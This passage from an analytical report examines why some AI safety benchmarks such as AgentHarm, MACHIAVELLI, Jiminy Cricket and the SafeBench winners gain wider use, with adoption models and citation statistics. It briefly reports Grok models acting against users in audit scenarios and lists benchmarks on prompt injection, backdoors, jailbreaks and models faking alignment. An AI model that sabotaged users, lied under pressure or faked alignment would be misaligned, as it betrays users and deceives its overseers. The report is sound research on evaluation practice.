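| o1-mini | 15.0% | 59.6% | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 82.7% | 65 |
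| GPT-4o mini | 61.0% | 74.1% | 51 |

Llama 3.1 405B falls from first place to last. It refused most harmful requests but also did poorly on the harmless ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already noticed that Llama models struggled to write tool commands in the correct format. AgentHarm's harm score makes an incompetent model look safe, much as Jiminy Cricket's Immorality score would favour an agent that stood still. But AgentHarm also includes the harmless tasks, so outsiders can detect the problem and correct for it.

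The Princeton scores are close to the original ones. GPT-4o mini had a harm score of 62.5% in the AgentHarm paper and 61.0% on the Princeton leaderboard. But every refusal rate on the leaderboard corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 176, while the paper describes a public test set of 264 tasks. The two sets of scores probably come from different selections of tasks, so they may be close partly by chance.

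### The suites feature by feature

The table compares the suites on the five features. Each cell names the source of the information.

| Feature | Jiminy Cricket | MACHIAVELLI | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and running time | Hendrycks and colleagues: 125 runs per method, with up to 15,000 training steps each | Mujtaba and colleagues: several hours of training per agent and game | Andriushchenko and colleagues: about ten minutes, and $1 to $4 for GPT-4o plus up to $0.50 for the judge |
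| Headline scores | Hendrycks and colleagues: three | Inspect Evals: two kinds, for achievements and unethical actions | Andriushchenko and colleagues: one, with the refusal rate as a second measure |
| Leaderboard | Hendrycks and colleagues: none announced | Mujtaba and colleagues: none used; they ran their own baselines | *AgentHarm Benchmark*: six models, all from 2024 |
| Model type assumed | Hendrycks and colleagues: agent that learns each game and types commands | Mujtaba and colleagues: agent that learns each game, or language model that picks from a menu | Andriushchenko and colleagues: chat model that can use tools |
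| Link to capability | Hendrycks and colleagues: not measured | Ren and colleagues: more capable chat models behave worse (−0.50) | Andriushchenko and colleagues: within a model family, more capable models do more harm unless they refuse |

### Which differences could explain the gap

Running time is the most convincing difference. Mujtaba and colleagues ran only ten of MACHIAVELLI's 30 test games, citing training time as a reason. If training took four hours per game, one agent would need five days for the full set. For Jiminy Cricket, Ammanabrolu and colleagues wanted a model with 11 billion parameters to judge the agent's commands, but consulting it at every step would have taken too much computing power, so they used it to train a model about a hundredth of the size. AgentHarm takes ten minutes, and a developer can run it on each new model without training anything.

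Much of Jiminy Cricket's difficulty comes from the type of model it requires. Ammanabrolu and colleagues estimate that a player of *Zork I*, one of its games, can type around 10¹⁴ different commands at each step. The agents of 2021 made little progress even with a great deal of help. To use the benchmark to test whether a chat model behaves ethically, a researcher would have had to build an agent around the model first.

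MACHIAVELLI largely removed the compatibility obstacle, because a language model can pick actions from a menu, as GPT-4 did in the original paper, so compatibility can't explain why MACHIAVELLI trails AgentHarm. Running time is also a weaker explanation for language models, since they need no training on each game. If set-up was the remaining obstacle, the Inspect version should bring in new users, although they still have to install a separate repository because Inspect Evals lists it in its register of externally maintained benchmarks. Counting the papers that use the Inspect version over the next year or two would be a simple test of whether ease of running matters.

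The number of scores a benchmark produces is a weaker explanation. Mujtaba and colleagues report 19 numbers for each agent, which is hard to fit into a release publication. But academics who run AgentHarm report six numbers and have invented a seventh, so a benchmark with many scores can still attract them. Unlike MACHIAVELLI, AgentHarm has one number that is meaningful by itself. MACHIAVELLI is meant to measure the trade-off between reward and good behaviour, so a researcher who reports only one of the two leaves out the result.

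The Princeton leaderboard does not explain why AgentHarm is used more widely than MACHIAVELLI. As of November 2025, it listed no model from 2025, although xAI had by then reported AgentHarm results in several release publications. A link to capability cannot explain the difference either, because more capable models tend to do worse on both benchmarks.

The first of two differences outside the five features is how much researchers can trust the labels. If crowdworkers agree with Jiminy Cricket's full label only a quarter of the time, a researcher can blame the labels for a bad score. Most of AgentHarm's checks are harder to dispute because they test simple facts, such as whether an agent wrote to the right address.

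AgentHarm also measures something developers already train for. xAI trains its models to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law, and it reports AgentHarm results directly below its own refusal tests. If the score is poor, the company knows which kind of training to improve. It is less obvious what a company should do about a model that steals in a fantasy game, where stealing may be part of the story and a human player would do the same.

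Release dates complicate all of these explanations. Chu and colleagues count nearly 50,000 papers on language-model safety in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Jiminy Cricket came out a year before ChatGPT and AgentHarm almost two years after it, so AgentHarm had far more potential users from the start. By then developers were also selling agents with tools, so they had a practical reason to test them. The government institute that sponsored AgentHarm also makes Inspect, so the benchmark worked in a popular harness from the day of its release. With three cases and this many differences, nobody can separate the effects of ten-minute runs and good timing.

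### Newer tests of agents' behaviour

*SafeArena* (2025) tests agents that use websites. Like AgentHarm, it pairs harmful tasks with safe ones and measures how often the agent refuses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of the harmful requests, while Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused. SafeArena suits current models better than a text adventure does. But it covers misuse by the person giving the instructions, so it does not replace MACHIAVELLI, which tests what an agent does on its own initiative to reach a goal.

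The Grok 4.20 card suggests that developers do want to measure such behaviour. xAI built an internal auditing tool from Petri 2.0, which Anthropic researchers released in 2026. The tool turns handwritten scenarios into detailed situations that pressure the model to misbehave. One type of audit checks whether the model sabotages its users when they do something highly unethical, such as deliberately flooding a village. Grok 4.20 acted against the user in 14% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 23% for Grok 4.

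This approach avoids several of the game suites' problems. It works on chat models, needs no training, gives a single rate for each kind of behaviour, and uses scenarios closer to an agent's real work. But the scenarios aren't fixed, so it is not a benchmark in the usual sense. xAI says it has revised the tool to make the scenarios more realistic and will keep doing so. If another company or an academic built their own tool from Petri, they could not compare the resulting rates with xAI's.

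Fixed benchmarks have the opposite problem: they may not work with new kinds of model. xAI also used a modified version of MASK, a 2025 benchmark of whether models lie under pressure. It could not test the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 with MASK, because the test requires replacing the instructions that coordinate the agents. The card has no AgentHarm result for the multi-agent version either, possibly because AgentHarm requires a model to use the benchmark's own simulated tools.

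## How the features combine, and the effect of reputation and an early lead

Jiminy Cricket, MACHIAVELLI and AgentHarm differ in too many ways at once to show whether a strength in one feature makes up for a weakness in another. The Center for AI Safety guide takes the view that it doesn't, because the qualities of a benchmark multiply. The guide contains no formula, but the simplest one that fits its description is

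users = N × q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅

Here N is the number of researchers who know the benchmark and work on its subject. Each q is the share of them who are not put off by one of five features: ease of running, the headline score, the leaderboard, compatibility with their models, and the link to capability. If N is 1,000 and each feature puts off a fifth of those who remain, 800 get past the first feature, 640 get past the second, and about 330 become users.

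| Benchmark | Features | Average | Product | Users out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 328 |
| B | Four at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 66 |

The averages are close, but A gets five times as many users. The formula also implies that designers should work on the weakest feature. Raising B's worst feature from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles its users to 131, while raising one of its good features from 0.9 to 1 adds only seven. If the average determined use, both improvements would add the same number of users.

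If use is proportional to the product of a benchmark's feature values, it also concentrates on a few benchmarks. Suppose 32 benchmarks cover every combination of five features, each valued at 0.9 or 0.3. Each feature valued at 0.9 rather than 0.3 triples the number of users. The one benchmark with five good features gets 24% of all use, the six with at least four get 63%, and the bottom 16 share 10%. If use were proportional to the average instead, the top six would get 25% and the bottom 16 would get 41%.

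### What would refute the formula

Benchmarks that are very weak in one feature but still popular would be evidence against the formula. AdvBench has 520 items, many of them near-duplicates, while the guide recommends a few thousand, and outsiders kept using it. But one such case doesn't settle much, because the guide says only that a deficiency "may" prevent a benchmark from having impact, and a defender of the formula could reply that the number of items never mattered much to jailbreak researchers. To rule out such after-the-fact explanations, someone would have to rate each feature before looking at how much the benchmark is used.

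A better test would measure what happens when one feature improves. Suppose joining an evaluation harness raises two benchmarks' ease of running from 0.3 to 0.9. The other four features multiply to 0.6 for the first benchmark and 0.1 for the second. With 1,000 potential users each, the formula predicts that the first gains 360 users and the second gains 60, which triples the users of both. If the features added instead of multiplying, both would gain the same number. Roughly equal gains across good and bad benchmarks would therefore refute the formula, and gains in proportion to earlier use would support it. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

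### Preferential attachment

The guide also claims that the most used benchmarks are the most likely to be used further. This process, preferential attachment, can produce a few very popular benchmarks even if none is better than the rest. In its simplest form, the chance that the next researcher picks benchmark i is

chance of i = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

where uᵢ is the number of times people have already used it. Take two equally good benchmarks, A and B, each with one use, by its own authors. Eight outside researchers then choose in turn. The table shows one possible run.

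| Outside researcher | Uses of A so far | Uses of B so far | Chance of choosing A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | B |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 60% | A |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 67% | A |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 71% | A |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 75% | A |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | 78% | B |

A ends with seven uses and B with three, so the ninth researcher has a 70% chance of picking A. A's lead came from the first two choices, not from any quality of the benchmark. Under this rule, every split of the eight outsiders, from 8–0 to 0–8, is equally likely, so a split of 6–2 or wider happens two times in three, compared with 29% of the time if the researchers ignored each other and tossed coins. With 100 researchers, copying gives one benchmark at least three quarters of them about half the time, while coin tosses would do so less than once in a million.

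The formula can account for differences in quality by multiplying each uᵢ by a quality score. Suppose B's quality score is 25% higher than A's, but A leads by seven uses to three. The next researcher still has a 65% chance of choosing A. B grows faster and eventually catches up, but on average only when each benchmark has roughly 200 uses, which is probably more than most safety benchmarks ever get. So quality can make little difference during a benchmark's useful life.

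Researchers have sensible reasons to choose a benchmark that others already use, since it has published baselines, known faults and readers who understand the score. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) adds that reviewers often object when a paper does not evaluate its method on some well-known dataset, so researchers learn that using one is safer. The paper's example is GLUE, a suite of language tasks that models later mastered. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them reported GLUE results. *The Benchmark Lottery* argues that the quality of the test items, or even what the test measures, need not determine which benchmark becomes standard.

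They also describe how a benchmark can gain its lead by accident. A test of whether models match verbs to their subjects became more popular after papers used it to show an advantage of older recurrent networks over Transformers, the design behind today's language models. But a benchmark may also fizzle out if its metric or set-up is inconvenient, they say. These remarks about uptake rest on examples and the researchers' own experience.

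"The Benchmark Lottery" measured how much the choice of benchmark affects which model appears best. It took the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and ranked the models on every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different top models. A researcher whose method does badly on the standard test therefore has a motive to use another, which works against concentration on one benchmark unless reviewers insist on the standard test.

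Simple preferential attachment fails to explain one thing about safety benchmarks, which is how a leader can lose its position other than by chance. TruthfulQA went from appearing in eight of 29 releases in the 2024 count to appearing in none of the ten that Desai and colleagues examined. Dehghani and colleagues expect leaders to fade when researchers consider a task solved or can no longer make meaningful progress. They also point out that latecomers have to compete with many specialised tricks, so popularity can make a benchmark harder to enter. The advantage of an early lead therefore wears off, at a rate that may depend on design, especially on how much room for improvement remains.

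### How concentrated the use of datasets is

The best evidence on concentration comes from machine learning in general. Koch, Denton and colleagues, in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), studied dataset use between 2015 and 2020 with records from Papers with Code, the site that Meta closed in 2025. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If xᵢ is the number of uses of dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

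G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The team multiplied the Gini coefficient, G, by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. A value of 0 means researchers use all datasets equally, and 1 means they use only one. By 2020 the median corrected coefficient for the 133 research tasks in the study was 0.60, which is the value for five datasets with 11, 5, 2, 1 and 1 uses. After allowing for the size and age of each task, the team estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. The rise was smaller for language tasks, the area closest to today's safety benchmarks.

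Concentration rose even though researchers kept making new datasets. In more than half of the tasks, at least 62.5% of the datasets in use were created for that task. But in more than half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of the papers used datasets created for other tasks. Most researchers passed over the new datasets, much as they have with safety benchmarks.

Such concentration doesn't prove that a few benchmarks are better designed, because the two formulas above both produce a few popular benchmarks and a long tail. The 32 imaginary benchmarks with multiplying features have a corrected Gini coefficient of 0.60, which matches the real median only by luck, since the values 0.9 and 0.3 are invented. Preferential attachment among identical benchmarks that start level gives an average coefficient of 0.50 once many researchers have chosen, and a head start for older benchmarks can push it higher.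 The uneven counts in the SafetyPrompts review could also come from either process. Supporting the design account requires evidence about which benchmarks become popular, which the shape of the distribution doesn't provide.

Koch and colleagues also found that more than half of 43,140 dataset uses were of datasets from just 12 institutions, nearly all Western universities and companies. The count leaves out CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two very popular image datasets, because the database of authors did not include the dissertation that introduced them. With them included, seven institutions account for more than half of uses. The Gini coefficient for institutions exceeded 0.80 in the later years.

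The researchers suggest, but did not test, that there is a "Matthew effect", in which success brings further success to popular benchmarks and the institutions behind them. They also give legitimate reasons for concentration. A field has to work on a dataset together for a while to find out whether it is any good, and some datasets need money or private records that only a few institutions have. The usage data are also imperfect, because Papers with Code sometimes counted a dataset as used when its name appeared several times in a paper, although the team removed many doubtful cases.

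### Reputation and backing

Citations of safety benchmarks seem to be more closely related to the reputations of individual authors than to those of their institutions. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the highest h-index among a paper's authors correlated at 0.71 with the paper's citation density. They also ran an exploratory regression on the 31 benchmarks with eight characteristics of authors, institutions and visibility. The h-index remained a strong predictor of citations (p = 0.002), while two rankings of the authors' universities added almost nothing. The team warns that eight predictors are too many for 31 papers. The authors' total citations even had a negative effect in the regression, probably because they overlap so much with the h-index.

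Chu and colleagues leave open whether famous authors get extra attention, do better work, or both. Reverse causation, at least, seems a minor problem for the h-index. A successful benchmark adds thousands to its authors' citation counts, but as one paper it can directly raise their h-index by only one.

Some of their evidence suggests that attention matters apart from the quality of the code, though it comes from GitHub stars and survey opinions, which don't measure uptake. Twelve of the benchmark teams released their code before their paper, and 11 of those repositories gained a surge of stars when the paper appeared. Since the code was already public, the surge probably came from the announcement. In their survey of 42 researchers, most thought that an author's prominence affects how much influence a paper or repository has. Four, unprompted, named blog posts from major laboratories such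 as OpenAI or Anthropic as a substantial source of visibility.

The better-work explanation is harder to check. Experienced researchers know what their colleagues will tolerate, so they may choose better problems or more convenient formats, and a code-quality tool would not detect either. Chu and colleagues also point out that there is no accepted measure of scientific quality that works on a large scale.

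In the multiplicative formula, publicity increases N, the number of researchers who know the benchmark. If 5,000 researchers know the lopsided benchmark B from the first table, it gets about 328 users, the same as the well-rounded benchmark A gets when 1,000 know it. Reputation can therefore raise usage enough to hide a design fault completely. It can also make a good feature look important if famous authors happen to favour it.

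Comparing benchmarks by the same people holds reputation roughly constant. Hendrycks co-authored MMLU, ETHICS, HarmBench, MACHIAVELLI and Jiminy Cricket. MMLU became a standard entry in model release publications, while Jiminy Cricket has few known outside users. The comparison is loose, because his reputation grew over the years these benchmarks came out and they serve different fields, but it shows that a well-known author isn't enough to attract outside researchers.

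### Whether quality predicts use

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, rated 24 benchmarks directly. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers and drew up 46 criteria covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. At least two team members scored each benchmark, giving 15 points for each criterion it fully met, 10 for each it partly met, 5 for each it mentioned but did not meet, and 0 otherwise. The team considers an average of 10 reasonably good.

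MMLU, one of the most widely reported language-model tests, scored lowest with 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Anthropic reported both in its announcement of Claude 3 without mentioning the difference in quality, and the Inspect harness offers both. Some of the criteria, such as reporting a score's floor and ceiling and the human and random results, come from a Center for AI Safety guide that MMLU's first author helped write. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), which summarizes the study for policymakers, stresses that quality varies widely even among benchmarks that developers and governments rely on.

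High quality in this sense is not necessary for wide use. The study can't show whether it helps, because Reuel and colleagues gave priority to commonly used benchmarks. Suppose 10% of bad benchmarks and 50% of good ones become widely used. A sample of widely used benchmarks would contain both kinds and show little relation between quality and popularity, even though the good ones were five times as likely to succeed. A study of whether quality helps would need to include neglected benchmarks as well.

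Implementation was the weakest stage, with an average score of 6.2. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy script for reproducing their published results, and 14 neither reported statistical uncertainty nor ran the same model more than once. The scores suggest that benchmarks can be widely used despite these weaknesses, perhaps because harnesses such as Inspect supply the missing scripts.

In *BetterBench*, design and usability scores had a correlation of 0.69, so a benchmark with poor design tended to be awkward to use as well. This makes it hard to tell which feature matters, because few benchmarks are good at one and bad at the other. *BetterBench* also averages all criteria with equal weight, so excellent documentation can make up for missing evaluation code in the score. Hendrycks and Woodside deny that it can do so in practice. Reuel and colleagues publish the score on every criterion,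 so someone could extend the ratings to neglected benchmarks. If the multiplicative account is right, the lowest score should predict use better than the average does.

### SafeBench

The SafeBench competition comes closer to a test, because its judges rated benchmarks on something like design before most had much chance to spread. The Center for AI Safety opened it on 25 March 2024 and closed it on 25 February 2025. Benchmarks released before the competition opened could not win, so the winners are all similar in age. Entries also had to separate safety clearly from general capabilities.

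The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) announced the results of the competition, which nearly 100 benchmarks entered. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. Eight benchmarks won a total of $250,000.

| Benchmark | Prize | What it tests | Size |
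|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Hacking skills | 40 tasks from security competitions |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Agents' resistance to planted instructions | 97 tasks, 629 security test cases |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Hidden triggers that make a model misbehave | Over 200 experiments |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Attacks on real flaws in web applications | 40 flaws |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Jailbreaks of models that accept images | 20,000 text prompts, 8,000 image inputs |
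| Poser | $20,000 | Ways of detecting models that only pretend to be aligned | 324 pairs of models |
| SAD | $20,000 | Models' knowledge of themselves and their situation | Over 13,000 questions |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Finding errors in biology laboratory protocols | A varied set of common protocols |

Cybench has the best-documented use. By the time of the award, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and Anthropic had used it to evaluate leading models, as Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* also reports. The prize can't have caused this use by three outside organizations, which came in well under a year. AgentDojo had also appeared at NeurIPS 2024 before it won. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition* reports that it had attracted a lot of interest, but the company helped to build it and gives no numbers.

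Cybench does not fit the guide's checklist well. The judges praised the first-prize winners for using large datasets, but Cybench has only 40 tasks, so its success rate moves in steps of 2.5 percentage points. Government evaluators wanted to know whether models could do professional hacking tasks, and 40 realistic tasks evidently served them better than thousands of easier questions would have. Either the number of items is not one of the qualities that multiply, or a strong connection to a real problem can make up for having few items.

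Later in 2025, after the awards, xAI's model card for Grok 4 also reported results on three of the winners, Cybench, AgentDojo and BioLP-bench. It included AgentHarm too, which appeared in the same period as the SafeBench entries and is not among the winners. AgentHarm later appeared in four more of xAI's release publications, so a benchmark of the same age could do well without the prize. But one developer's choices are weak evidence, and nobody seems to have published a count of outside runs for all eight winners and a matched set of rivals.

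Other mentions are even weaker evidence of outside use. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench*, an entry in a database of benchmark results, lists results for eight models on all 40 tasks, but Cybench itself comes from Stanford. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes both Cybench and CVE-Bench for people who build such tests, which shows that practitioners know the benchmarks but not that they run them.

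Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because the prize brought the winners publicity. A law school and a security company publicised their winners, and the Center for AI Safety said it hoped for wider adoption of all eight. More use after April 2025 could come from this attention, from good design, or from the lead that Cybench and AgentDojo already had. That lead may also have influenced the judges. Hendrycks was one of the four judges, so the awards partly reflect the theory of good benchmarks that they might otherwise help to test.

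Comparing first-prize winners with second-prize winners would remove some of the publicity effect, since all eight appeared in the same announcements. But with three first-prize winners and five second-prize winners, the difference would be statistically significant in a two-sided test only if every first-prize winner got more use than every second-prize winner.

The roughly 90 entries that won nothing would be more informative, because they had no prize publicity and the judges presumably formed a view of each. If the centre released the judges' ratings, researchers could check whether the better-rated losers got more outside use, allowing for their authors' reputations and any use before the competition closed. A sample of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.3. Comparing the lowest-rated winners with the highest-rated losers would give an estimate of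 how much the prize itself affected outside use, because entries just above and below the cutoff should be about equally good.
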